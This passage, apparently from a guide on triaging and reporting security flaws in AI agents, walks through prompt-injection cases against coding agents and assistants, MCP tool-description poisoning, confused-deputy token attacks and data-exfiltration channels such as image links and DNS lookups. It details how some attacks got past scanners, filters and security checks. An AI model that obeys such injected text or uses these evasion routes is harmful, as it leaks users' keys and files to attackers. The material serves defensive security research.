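In AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief*, the user instead asks a coding agent to check whether a third-party library is secure. Injections scattered through the library's source code make the agent run the attacker's code on the user's machine. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in modes that let them approve many of their own actions, and it needed no plugins or special configuration files. The user asked for the inspection because the library might be dangerous, so the case easily meets the third condition.

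Some attacks through repositories involve no prompt injection. ClawdBytes (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, CVE-2026-33068, that let a repository's settings file switch off permission checks before the program had asked whether the user trusted the folder. Ordinary software read the attacker's file, so the model did not have to follow any instruction. ClawdBytes also describes a flaw in Codex that let commands hidden in a branch name run during set-up. OpenAI rated it critical and had fixed it by 5 February 2026. Both are conventional bugs in AI products, and labelling them prompt injection makes them harder to triage.

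Mozilla's 0DIN programme described a more awkward example, relayed by Falcon Internet. A repository contains normal-looking set-up instructions and no malware. The package installs but then fails with a plausible error. A coding agent tries to fix the error by running the initialisation script, which looks up an internet record that the attacker controls and downloads a malicious program. 0DIN says Claude Code was trying to fix an error and never decided to open a shell.

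The attacker wrote the instructions, the victim's agent read them, and the harm is serious. Whether the agent exceeded its task depends on what the user asked for. Running the script is normal if the user asked the agent to get the project working, but it exceeds the task if the user only wanted an explanation of the code. A good report should therefore include the user's exact request as well as the attacker's text.

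### Comment and Control

Many software projects run AI agents automatically on GitHub, a site for hosting and collaborating on code. An outsider can propose a change, called a pull request, or open an issue to report a problem. Either can start a workflow in which an agent reads the outsider's text. The workflow may also hold the project's passwords and access keys.

SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that Aonan Guan, a security engineer, used this to attack three agents, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. Guan named the method "Comment and Control" because the attacker can send instructions and receive stolen data through GitHub itself. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account of 15 April.

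The simplest attack was on Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for security problems. The tool copied the pull request's title directly into its prompt, let the agent run any command, and gave those commands access to the workflow's keys. When Guan put instructions in a title, the agent followed them, found the keys and published them in its review as a security finding.

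Google's Gemini CLI Action had a similar weakness. Text in an issue and its comments made the agent post its own Gemini key where anyone could read it.

GitHub's Copilot agent was better protected. It removed sensitive values from the environment in which the agent's commands ran, scanned proposed changes for keys, and restricted which internet addresses the agent could contact. Guan got past all three. The commands could still inspect other running processes that held the keys, a simple encoding hid the keys from the scanner, and the agent could send data to GitHub because it needed to do so for its work. The attacker's instructions were in a part of the issue that GitHub does not display, so a maintainer who assigned the issue to Copilot would see only a harmless request.

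| Agent | What the victim does | First response | Reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | Nothing, once the workflow is set up | Anthropic rated it 9.4 out of 10, critical | $100 | Anthropic blocked one command and updated its documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action | Nothing, once the workflow is set up | Google accepted the report | $1,337 | Google credited five researchers |
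| GitHub Copilot agent | Assigns the issue to Copilot | GitHub closed the report as a known issue | $500 | GitHub reopened it and said it was exploring further restrictions |

The payment figures come from Guan's account. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* confirms the $500 payment and dates it to March, but describes Google's payment as undisclosed.

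All three attacks meet the four conditions, even though the victims may not have typed anything when the attack happened. A maintainer who sets up a review workflow has made a standing request to review whatever comes in, and that request does not include publishing the project's keys. However, GitHub by default does not give a workflow's secrets to pull requests from outsiders' copies of a project, so the pull-request attack works only on projects that have made those secrets available.

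Anthropic accepted Guan's report, but told Guan that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That is a useful warning to maintainers, but it would be a poor reason to reject a report, since the tool is meant to read code that may come from strangers. Anthropic's fix blocked the command Guan had used to list running processes, but Guan points out that other commands reveal the same information. Permitting only a short list of commands would be safer.

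GitHub first said that it could not reproduce the attack and that the issue was already known. Guan replied with evidence from the agent's code that GitHub had built a filter to prevent this kind of leak. That was a good argument because it identified a protection that had failed. GitHub reopened the report but still called the problem a known architectural limitation and described the $500 as a thank-you.

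So an attack can meet all four conditions and still not earn a normal reward. Willison (2025) noted in November that Google's page for Antigravity, its AI coding tool, listed data theft and code execution through prompt injection as known issues. Reports of them were therefore not eligible for a bounty while Google worked on a fix, even if the attacks were real.

### Attacks that work later and warnings that come too late

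An instruction can take effect after the conversation in which the agent first reads it. Gemini can store facts about its user in a long-term memory called Saved Info. If an email gets Gemini to save a false entry there, the assistant may act on it days later, when the email is no longer in its context. Nassi and colleagues suggest blocking changes to this memory after a tool has brought in outside data.

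The delay makes the report harder to prove, though it doesn't change who wrote the text, whose agent read it or whether the user wanted the result. The researcher has to show both how the instruction got into memory and what it did in a later session, preferably on a fresh test account so that triage staff can rule out other causes. For Google's context manipulation category, showing how the instruction got into memory may be enough.

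An injection can also persist outside the model's memory, in stored files. Cline, a coding agent, had a workflow that used AI to sort incoming issues. According to Willison, a prompt injection in an issue could alter files that a separate nightly workflow later loaded, and thereby steal the keys used to publish Cline. A researcher reported this privately, but Cline's developers did not act promptly. An anonymous attacker then published a modified version of Cline, which installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on the machines of people who updated. The attacker did nothing worse, though they apparently could have. The people who received this version had never used the agent that read the malicious issue, so an injection can harm people other than the one whose agent was hijacked.

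In 2026, researchers at Salt Labs tested the Gmail connection of Manus, a general-purpose agent from the startup Butterfly Effect, according to TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email*. They first sent an email containing a hidden instruction. Manus identified it as malicious and told the user. But the researchers noticed that Manus had begun to follow the instruction before a security check stopped it, so they looked for one that the check would not recognise in time.

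They tried several encodings and succeeded with JSFuck, an obscure way of writing JavaScript with very few different characters. Manus apparently tried to decode the text to read it, but its decoding method ran the text as a program on the server. Manus warned the user that the email was suspicious only after the program had run.

The attack succeeded despite the warning, because the code had already run. A late warning can limit the damage if the user can undo the action, as with a deleted calendar event, but the user can't undo the leak of a contract. So a late warning may affect a flaw's severity, but it should not decide whether there is a flaw.

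The harm in the Manus case is less obvious because Salt Labs ran only a basic test statement. But security programmes generally don't expect researchers to cause real damage, and running code of one's choice on somebody else's system is normally serious in itself. How serious depends on what the code can reach. Many agents routinely run code in a sandbox, but here the code came from a stranger's email, and the agent had access to the victim's Gmail. Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an earlier attack that gives an idea of the possible consequences. Injected text made Manus open its internal development server to the internet and give the attacker the password.

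Salt Labs reported its finding through Meta's bug bounty programme and says that the flaw has since been fixed.

### Genuine documentation and hostile packages

In all of these attacks, somebody wrote text or code to mislead an agent. The security startup Pandex found a way to compromise agents without doing that.

Many websites now have an llms.txt file, which gives AI agents a short guide to the site or product. For software, the guide often includes installation commands. A command such as "install package X" downloads whatever program has that name in a public registry. If nobody has registered the name, anyone can claim it and upload a program.

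Pandex searched these files for names that nobody owned. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports 8,565 files and 237 bad references. Xakep's *Ошибки в llms.txt вынуждают Claude, Codex и Hermes запускать чужой код* (2026) reports 8,265 files and 227 instructions, from 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. Xakep and TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* both report that the unclaimed names appeared on 120 domains. Whichever totals are right, the problem affected a small share of the sites. Some references were misspelled or out of date, and others pointed to expired web domains.

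The researchers registered some of the names and uploaded harmless programs that contacted their server when run. The first contact came after four minutes, according to Tom's Hardware. Xakep reports a contact from a Fortune 500 company's network within an hour, followed by dozens from other companies. Pandex found that Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent had taken part in the installations.

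Pandex also tested models directly by asking them, in one sentence, to build and run a project using all of a vendor's documentation. The request did not mention llms.txt or contain a link. The models that Tom's Hardware calls GPT-5 Luna and Sol ran the planted program at least 90% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8, at medium effort, ran it 30% of the time. Tom's Hardware links the higher rates to the greater autonomy of frontier models. That may be part of the reason, but different companies also train their models differently.

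At least one real attacker had the same idea. Documentation from Clerk, which makes login software, included a command that named a package missing from the public registry until somebody registered the name and uploaded malware. Clerk corrected the file after Pandex warned it. Clerk said that agents were safe if they got the program from one of its own packages, but that others could have installed the malware.

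This does not quite meet the definition of a reportable injection. The attacker controlled a package, but the vendor wrote the text that the agent read, and wrote it in good faith. The user had also asked the agent to follow the vendor's documentation, so installing the listed packages was part of the task, even though the user did not want a stranger's program.

Fixing models' inability to tell commands from data would probably not solve this problem, although Xakep attributes it to that weakness, which also underlies prompt injection. A model that could tell them apart perfectly would still have a good reason to run the installation command, because the user told it to use the documentation. A human developer who copied the command would install the same malware.

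Responsibility for the flaw therefore falls first on the company that published the documentation. The flaw is easy to identify and has obvious victims, and the company can fix it by correcting a line or registering the missing name. A researcher should report it to that company, although the company's bounty may not cover documentation mistakes.

The maker of the agent has some responsibility too. An agent could check who published a package and when, or ask the user before installing one that appeared last week. Tom's Hardware points out that such checks take up much of the time and computing that llms.txt is supposed to save. Still, ordinary security software is unlikely to catch the problem, because the download looks like a trusted tool fetching a package from a trusted registry.

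Under a rule like Anthropic's, a report to the agent's maker would be strongest if the agent had skipped a permission check before installing the package. A programme that defines its scope by outcome, like Google's, might accept the report even without a skipped check, because an attacker ran code on a victim's machine.

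## Abuse of tool protocols: flaws in MCP servers, clients and the standard itself

When a bad installation command reaches an agent through a vendor's documentation, a researcher has to decide whether the vendor or the agent's maker is responsible. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) involves more parties, so a flaw in the mail assistant's tools could be the responsibility of a server's author, the host's maker, the standard's maintainers, or the user who connected a server without looking at it closely.

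What an MCP server can access depends largely on where it runs. A remote server runs on somebody else's computer, and the client contacts it over the web. A local server is a program on the user's own machine, which the host starts by running a command, usually from a configuration file. The two exchange messages through the program's standard input and output, an arrangement called stdio. A remote server receives only what the client sends it, while a local server can do whatever its user can do, including reading private files and installing software, unless something confines it.

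Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) sorts the threats into twelve categories. Several of these, such as missing rate limits and insufficient logging, are weak defences that a researcher could hardly demonstrate as attacks. A coarser division is more useful for deciding who should get a report:

- coding errors in a server or client
- tool descriptions that are hostile, or become hostile after the user approves them
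- misused authority, where a server acts with a token or permission meant for another party
- hostile content that arrives through a sound server
- configuration that the host keeps trusting after it has changed

### Coding errors

mcp-remote is a small program for hosts that can only start local servers. It runs locally and passes messages to and from a remote server. If that server requires a login, it supplies the address of the login page and mcp-remote opens it in the user's browser.

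MCPowered's *MCP security best practices* explains that mcp-remote versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 passed an address returned by the server to a helper package, which passed it to the operating system's shell, the program that interprets typed commands. A hostile server could therefore return an address containing a command, and the user's machine would run it. Or Peles of the security firm JFrog found the flaw, and JFrog published it in July 2025 as CVE-2025-6514, with a severity of 9.6 out of 10.

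This attack works without fooling a language model. The user chose to connect to the hostile server, but that meant trusting it only with some data, and mcp-remote let it take over the machine. The maintainers of mcp-remote were able to fix the flaw on their own, in version 0.1.16. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* now requires clients to reject login addresses that are not ordinary web addresses, and forbids them to open any address through a shell.

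MCP Inspector, the MCP project's own tool for testing servers, had a comparable flaw. It runs a proxy that can start other programs on the developer's machine. The proxy did not check who was sending it requests, so a malicious web page in the developer's browser could make it run a command. Oligo Security reported the flaw (CVE-2025-49596), and the project fixed it in version 0.14.1 by requiring a secret token for each session and checking where requests came from.

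Flaws like these are the easiest to report, because they are repeatable and one maintainer can fix the code. OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* lists two more with CVE numbers. A crafted web page could run code on a kubectl-mcp-server user's machine, and outsiders could steal keys from Archon OS without logging in. OX also found that MarkItDown, a file converter, could read any local file, but this got no CVE. A converter has to read files, so a report needs to show that somebody other than the user can choose which ones.

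### Hostile tool descriptions

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that a dishonest server author could steal a user's files through the tool descriptions that the model reads. Its demonstration server offered a tool for adding two numbers, but the tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read the user's configuration file and private login key and pass their contents to the tool as an extra input. When the user asked for a sum, the tool returned the correct answer and the server also received the files. Cursor, the AI code editor in the demonstration, asked for approval but displayed too little of the extra input for the user to see what it contained.

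In a second demonstration, a server offered a harmless tool that returned a random fact. After the user approved the tool, the server replaced its description with malicious instructions. These changed how the agent used a separate, legitimate WhatsApp server, and the agent sent the user's message history to the attacker's number. HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* lists the two techniques as separate risks: tools whose descriptions change after deployment, and "tool shadowing", in which a malicious server overrides a trusted server's tools.

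The WhatsApp server's author could have done little about this, and the hostile server's author was the attacker, so the defense has to come from the host. It can show users the full description, keep a copy of the version they approved, and ask for approval again if the text changes. The protocol lets servers notify clients that their tool list has changed, but a hostile server could leave out the notification, so the host has to compare the descriptions itself.

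The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has not settled whether the standard should require this. Its Security Interest Group, which routes security questions to the right maintainers, still has on its agenda whether to treat a change after approval as a versioning issue, a reason to ask for approval again, or a security event. A researcher who finds that a host accepts altered descriptions would therefore do better to report it to the host's maker, as a missing check in that product, than to the MCP project.

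These attacks matter most with remote servers, which can reach the user's files only through the agent. A poisoned description gives the attacker a way to reach them. The same is true of a local server in a sandbox. With a hostile local server outside a sandbox, the attacker can put the malicious code in the server itself and doesn't need to persuade a model to read the login key.

Users may also come across hostile servers more easily than they expect. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, published in April 2026, reports that the company got a trial malicious server into nine of the 11 MCP registries it tried.

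### Misused authority

When a user connects the mail assistant to a remote file server, the assistant needs proof that the user has allowed the connection. MCP uses OAuth, the system behind most "sign in with" buttons. The user logs in to an authorisation server, which issues an access token, a string that the client attaches to its requests. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts the MCP project, the authorisation server is responsible for determining what the user has granted, and the MCP server is responsible for checking the token and enforcing its limits.

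The trouble starts when an MCP server sits between a client and some other company's service. This proxy is a client of that service, and often has a single fixed identity there, whichever MCP client it is working for. The *Security Best Practices* guide describes how an attacker can exploit this:

1. The user connects through the proxy in the normal way and approves its access to, say, a document service. The service leaves a cookie in the user's browser recording that approval.
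2. The attacker registers their own client with the proxy and gives an address they control as the place to send the result.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts a new login for that client.
4. The user clicks. The document service recognises the proxy's identity and the cookie, so it skips the approval screen.
5. The proxy sends a login code to the attacker's address. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the document service as the user.

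Security engineers call this a confused deputy because the proxy has real authority and uses it for the wrong party. The document service's behavior was reasonable, since the user had approved the proxy. The proxy's operator has to fix the flaw by asking the user to approve each new client before contacting the document service. Every step involves conventional web security, so a researcher can prove the flaw with two test accounts and no AI model.

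A server can also misuse tokens. If it accepts tokens issued for other services, someone who steals a token from one of those services can use it at this server. If it forwards its client's token to another service, that service's logs may attribute the server's requests to someone else, which makes a theft harder to investigate.

The same failure occurred on a larger scale at Asana, which makes project-management software. In June 2025 the company warned customers that a bug in its new MCP server could have exposed one organisation's data to users in others. Asana said the cause was a software error, not a hack. The server had legitimate access to every customer's data but failed to separate the users it was acting for. Only Asana could fix the bug, and it took the server offline while it did.

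### A sound server with hostile content

In May 2025 Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through GitHub's official MCP server that did not rely on a flaw in the server. The user had a public repository and some private ones. The attacker opened an issue in the public repository, which anyone can do, and put instructions in it. When the user asked an agent to look through the open issues, the agent read the attacker's text, fetched information from the private repositories, and published it in a pull request on the public one.

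This is third-party prompt injection, and the server delivered the issue accurately. It used the user's own token, which covered all the repositories. A stricter token check would not have prevented the attack, because the requests came from the right client and carried the correct token for that user.

The host's maker can do the most. It could limit a session to one repository, or require approval before an agent that has read a public issue opens a private repository. Users can help by granting a token for the public repository only. The *Security Best Practices* guide recommends that clients start with minimal permissions and request more only when a task needs them. This would have protected a user who never needed the private repositories, but someone who works in public and private repositories all day will soon grant access to both.

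A report about such an attack should go to the host's maker and identify the check that the host lacked. A server author who is told "your server returned a malicious issue" can fairly answer that the server is supposed to return issues. Servers are sometimes partly at fault, for example if they offer only one broad permission when users need several narrow ones.

### Configuration that the host keeps trusting

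Each entry in a host's MCP configuration file contains a command that starts a local server, so anyone who can change the file can choose a program for the user's machine to run. In August 2025 two security firms published different ways to exploit this in Cursor.

Aim Security's attack, CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135), began with a hostile message in a public Slack channel. When the user asked Cursor to summarise recent messages, the agent followed the attacker's instructions and added an entry to the configuration file. Cursor ran the new command before the user could reject the edit.

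Check Point's attack, MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136), needed no prompt injection. An attacker who could edit a shared project added a harmless MCP entry, and a colleague approved it. The attacker then replaced the entry's command. Cursor had tied the approval to the entry's name, so it ran the new command without asking whenever the colleague opened the project. Cursor version 1.3 fixed both flaws and asks for approval again after any change to an entry.

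OX Security describes a similar attack on another editor, Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615), in which the victim visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt that looks legitimate. The site serves Windsurf different content from what the victim's browser shows, and that content makes the agent add an entry to the configuration file. Windsurf doesn't show the user what will change, and the new command runs at once. OX calls the attack "zero-click", which overstates it because the victim has to copy a prompt, but nothing the victim sees reveals that a program is about to run.

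*MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) proposed requiring any client with one-click installation of local servers to first show the exact command, including all its arguments, and wait for the user to approve it. The MCP project adopted the rule into the standard, but it applies to installation through a one-click feature, which the victims of these three attacks did not use. In CurXecute and the Windsurf attack the agent edited a file, and in MCPoison a colleague changed an entry that was already installed. A researcher would therefore have trouble showing that the host broke the rule as written. It is easier to show that the host asks for approval and then runs something the user never approved.

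### What the current specification requires

The current version of the MCP specification is dated 28 July 2026, and the next is due on 30 March 2027, according to the roadmap updated on 16 November (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The specification separates what implementers must do from what they should do. This matters to researchers because a violation of a "must" is hard to dismiss as a difference of opinion.

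Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. Servers that support it over the web should follow the OAuth rules, while local servers should instead take passwords and keys from the environment they run in. A server that lets anyone in can therefore comply with the standard. That may be fine for public weather data, but it would be a serious flaw in a server that offers medical records. A bug report would have to be based on the exposed records, since the standard doesn't require a login.

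When a server uses authorisation, a client must name the server for which it wants a token, and the server must reject any token issued for a different server. If the server needs to call another company's service, it must obtain a separate token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that tying a token to one server works only if the authorisation server supports it. Clients must send the server's name even without that support, so that the protection takes effect once support is added.

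The table combines these rules with those in the *Security Best Practices* guide and the chapter on tools.

| Duty | Who has it | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Let a human refuse a tool call | Host | Should |
| Show the full command and get approval before a one-click local installation | Client | Must |
| Run local servers in a sandbox with few privileges | Client | Should |
| Ask only for the permissions a task needs | Client | Should |
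| Name the intended server when requesting a token | Client | Must, if it uses authorisation |
| Reject tokens issued for another party, and never forward a client's token | Server | Must, if it uses authorisation |
| Get the user's consent for each new client | Proxy server with one fixed identity | Must, if clients can register themselves |

The standard's strict requirements mostly cover logins and installation, where a program can check compliance. The standard largely leaves to the host any decisions made while the agent is working, such as whether to let it open a private repository after reading a stranger's issue. It therefore gives firm support to a report about a misused token, but much less to one about prompt injection.

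The July version also removed sessions. Previously, a remote server could give a client a session identifier, and if the server treated it as proof of identity, anyone who obtained it could impersonate the user or feed messages to the user's agent. Akamai says the change eliminates session hijacking at the protocol level, but warns that applications now have to manage their own state, which creates new openings for attackers. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* similarly describes a shift of responsibility from the protocol to developers and operators.

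The Model Context Protocol change log points to one possible opening of this kind. A server that needs to remember something between calls now issues a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary tool input. Because the model writes tool inputs, a prompt injection could try to substitute another user's handle. The server would be safe from this if it checked who owns each handle. If it accepted any valid handle without that check, it would have much the same flaw as before, and its developer would be responsible.

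Authorisation is also still designed for a person who gives consent in a browser. The maintainers acknowledge in their roadmap that the caller is increasingly an agent acting for someone who is absent, and that existing servers rely on pasted keys and long-lived tokens. They plan to give agents their own identities and to give narrower authority to any sub-agents they start.

### Reporting a flaw to the MCP project

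The Model Context Protocol project takes vulnerability reports through GitHub's private advisory feature, in the repository that contains the flaw. The project maintains the specification and software development kits (SDKs) for building clients and servers in various programming languages. The SDKs often share the same patterns, so the maintainers who receive a report check the others for the flaw and try to release all the fixes together. If the specification caused the problem, they bring in its maintainers. GitHub assigns the CVE.

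The Model Context Protocol project accepts reports of flaws in the specification and the official SDKs, such as authorisation bypasses, leaked tokens and access to another customer's data. It does not accept reports on its example servers, which its *Security Policy* describes as teaching material that is not ready for production use. Developers do copy from examples, so a flaw in one can spread, but a researcher would have to report it to the maker of each product that copied it.

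Payment is less certain than it used to be. An older version of the policy for the Model Context Protocol example servers directed reports to Anthropic's HackerOne programme and mentioned bounties for SDKs Anthropic maintained. Anthropic donated MCP to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in 2025, and the project's current reporting instructions don't mention rewards. A researcher who hopes to be paid may do better reporting a flaw in a company's own product. OpenAI's Safety programme, for instance, includes MCP risks.

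The project excludes from its security scope attacks between a host and a local server the host has started, whichever side attacks. A malicious local server can already run any code on the user's machine, so the project treats a report that it can also crash the host as an ordinary bug. Such a report is in scope if the same code is reachable from a remote connection or if the attack escapes a sandbox.

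This reasoning is sound as long as the user, or someone the user trusts, chose the program. A long dispute in 2026 was about what happens when an attacker chooses it.

### The dispute over launching local servers

The official SDKs contain a function that starts a local server. The TypeScript version, which Cantina reproduces, takes a command and its arguments and asks the operating system to run them. It does not use a shell, so it avoids the mistake in mcp-remote, but it will run any program it is given. OX Security found that if the program is not an MCP server, the function returns an error only after the program has run.

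That is harmless if the developer has hard-coded the command. OX found many products in which an outsider could supply it.

Letta, a platform for building agents, let customers add their own MCP servers. Its web page offered only remote connections, but its backend also accepted local ones. OX altered a request on its way from the browser and ran commands on Letta's production servers.

LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, gave session tokens to anyone without a login, and a token was enough to add a server. LangFlow is designed to run on a user's own machine, but OX found more than 915 copies exposed to the internet. OX reported the flaw on 11 January 2026, and the maintainers acknowledged the report directly on 18 March.

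Flowise had tried to prevent such attacks by allowing only certain programs and removing special characters from the input. OX bypassed these protections in a single step by using an allowed program's option for running other commands.

The company counted more than 7,000 publicly accessible servers and estimated up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. According to Penligent, a security vendor, the danger arises when data flows from an untrusted source to the function. That doesn't happen in a product that always starts the same fixed server, so the larger number is a poor guide to how many instances an attacker could take over.

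OX wrote to Anthropic on 7 January 2026. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was an explicit part of how local servers work and that the design was "a secure default". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that this account comes from OX, and that Anthropic's only word on the record is "expected". Other developers took a similar view. LangChain, whose adapter passes commands to the same function, replied that application authors are responsible for checking untrusted input. The makers of FastMCP did not consider it a vulnerability, and Google's Gemini CLI team classed it as a known issue, with no CVE and no fix.

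OX argues that developers get no warning that the function is dangerous, so they will keep connecting it to user input. It also argues that a change in the SDKs would spread to every product built on them, whereas fixing products one at a time leaves the cause in place. OX suggested that developers define a list of complete commands in advance and let users choose only from it, or that the function refuse to run unless the developer sets an option with "unsafe" in its name.

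These products' developers worked independently and had different aims, but they all made the same mistake. Flowise's developers made it even though they knew about the risk. When so many people misuse a function in the same way, its design is probably part of the reason.

One defence of the design is that a function for starting local programs has to be able to start them. The MCP project maintains in its guidance that stdio is "not inherently vulnerable", but warns that a proxy which starts servers on request can let an attacker use a small flaw in a web page to take control of the whole machine. ARMO, a security company that accepts OX's technical findings, objects to singling out MCP. For years, code editors have been able to run tasks when a user opens a folder, and package managers have run scripts during installation. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, considers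 OX's report well researched but thinks its headline suggests something broader than the technical finding.

OX's remedies also have problems. The Flowise bypass shows that a list of permitted *programs* is weak, because common launchers can run almost anything. A list of complete commands would be much stronger, but it would suit a web platform better than a code editor, whose users expect to install servers the editor's developers have never heard of. The "unsafe" option is easy to implement, but OX's own example sets it on an ordinary fixed command. If developers have to set it for every local server, they will soon paste it in without thinking.

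Wondrasek argues in *The By Design Architectural Flaw and Why Patching Won't Solve MCP Security* that patching individual CVEs cannot remove the ability to start local programs, because it is part of the protocol's design. This is true, but it doesn't follow that anyone should remove it, since hosts need it to run local servers. The harm comes from outsiders being able to choose which program starts, and a patch can prevent that.

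### When an insecure default is a vulnerability

"Works as designed" is a weak defence on its own, because a design can be bad. MCP Inspector's proxy worked as designed when it accepted requests from anybody, but the project still treated that as a critical flaw. Such cases differ in what the victim or developer has to do before an attacker can get in.

The default in MCP Inspector was a vulnerability, because a developer who used the tool normally and then visited a malicious web page could lose control of the machine. A developer who uses the SDK's launch function normally, with a fixed command, is safe from this attack. The function is dangerous only when another developer connects it to input from people who should not be able to run programs, so it is better described as a hazard that makes vulnerabilities in other products more likely.

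By this test, a default is a vulnerability if ordinary, documented use exposes someone to a party they have not chosen to trust. Letta had a vulnerability because customers, who were supposed to configure agents, could run commands on Letta's own machines. Cursor also had one because it ran a different command from the one users had approved.

LangFlow is harder to judge, but it seems right to call this a flaw in the software, although the operators of those 915 copies share the blame because they chose to put them on the internet. Someone who ran LangFlow privately, as its developers intended, was fairly well protected. But people predictably put software with a web interface online, and a session token protects nothing if every visitor is given one. The developers could have required a login whenever the software accepted connections from other machines.

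If a consent screen shows only a server's name, the host's maker is responsible for whatever runs, as with other misleading confirmations. Showing the full command meets the standard's requirement, but Delimarsky concedes that people may approve malicious commands despite warnings and that attackers may disguise a command as legitimate.

OX's results suggest that when a hazard in shared software leads to flaws in products, the product flaws should be reported separately from the hazard. The ten entries in its table of CVEs all concern products that use MCP, such as LiteLLM and DocsGPT, and none concerns the launch function. Each product's maintainers could see an outsider running a command on their software, and did not have to settle the argument about the SDK first. A proposal to change the SDK belongs in the project's public process for improving the standard, where the number of affected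 products would be strong evidence.

The drawback is that patching is slow. When OX published the table, it marked three of the ten entries as patched. A safer launch function might have protected more products sooner, but only after their developers updated the SDK.

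## Data exfiltration: when information leaving an agent is a vulnerability

An attacker may be able to get someone's data through an agent's ordinary tools, without running a program on that person's machine, as happened with the mail assistant and the contract. This is data exfiltration, the movement of data to a party that its owner did not authorise to receive it. But agents also send data to other people as part of their job, when they answer emails, search the web or upload files, so a vulnerability report has to show why a particular transfer is a leak.

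### The parts of a leak

A leak has five parts. In the mail assistant's case they are:

- the data: a private contract
- the authority under which the agent read it: the user's permission to search their files
- the channel: the fetch tool, which sent out a web address containing passages from the contract
- the recipient: the stranger, whose server logged that address
- the missing permission: the user never agreed to send the contract to the stranger

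An agent can leak text it has written as well as files it was given. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a test with a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose, in this case to act as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described some symptoms. The attacker's server received the patient's name and ChatGPT's medical assessment, which was probably more valuable to a thief than the raw results.

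These leaks differ from ordinary break-ins mainly in the authority involved. In a conventional breach, the attacker often reads something that an access control should have blocked. The mail assistant's access control worked correctly, since the user was entitled to open the contract and the assistant was acting for the user, but nothing checked where the contract went next.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's explicit consent. Ravia compares it to a program with few privileges getting a more privileged program to read protected data for it. The term is broader than "leak" because it also covers cases where the model shows the result only to the user.

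The lack of permission can be the hardest part to prove, though it is easier when the product has a specific step for giving permission. For example, when a custom GPT calls an outside service, ChatGPT normally shows the user the destination and the data and asks for approval. In the doctor test, this screen never appeared, and ChatGPT told the user that the file had not gone anywhere. If a product has no such screen, the researcher has to argue from what the user asked for and what the company promises in its documentation.

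### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. In the mail assistant, file search provides the private data, the inbox exposes the agent to untrusted content (a "source" in OpenAI's terms), and the fetch tool provides external communication (a "sink").

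Removing the private data, the source or the sink stops the theft. Without private data, a hijacked agent has nothing to steal. It could still delete files, so this rule doesn't cover every harm from prompt injection.

Willison lists 14 AI products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Grok, in which researchers found this kind of leak between April 2023 and February 2025. He says the makers promptly fixed almost all such leaks, usually by closing the channel that let the data out. This makes commercial sense because an email assistant is not much use if it cannot read strangers' emails, but loses very little if it cannot display pictures from unknown websites.

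Willison does not trust filters to stop malicious instructions. Vendors advertise filters that catch 95% of attacks, a rate he calls a failing grade in web security. When users combine MCP tools from different sources, one tool may read private files, another may fetch public web pages and a third may send messages, so no single company can close the exfiltration channel.

The trifecta describes a risk. Many useful agents have all three capabilities, so a programme would be right to reject a report that showed only that an agent had them. The report needs to demonstrate an actual leak, with its five parts.

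### How data gets out

Closing the channel is harder than it sounds, because almost anything that contacts another computer can carry data.

**Images and links.** Many chat products display formatted text, so if the model's answer includes the address of an image, the user's browser fetches the image immediately. An attacker can get the model to write an image address that points to the attacker's server and ends with the stolen text. The server logs the text even if no image exists there. A link works the same way, but the user has to click it. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and put what it found into a link as invisible characters. Amazon dealt with a similar problem in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links.

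An agent can leak data through any tool that fetches a page, sends a message or posts a comment. In September 2025 the security firm Radware demonstrated ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent. Hidden text in an email made the agent search the victim's Gmail and visit a web address containing what it found. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the request came from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's browser and an employer's monitoring software might have no record of it. A researcher reporting an attack like this needs the log from the receiving server.

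**DNS lookups.** The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numbers that computers use to find each other. An attacker who owns a domain can get an agent to look up a name with stolen text added in front as a subdomain. Other computers pass the lookup along until it reaches the server responsible for the domain, which the attacker runs. The attacker can then read the text, even if the agent never manages to connect to anything.

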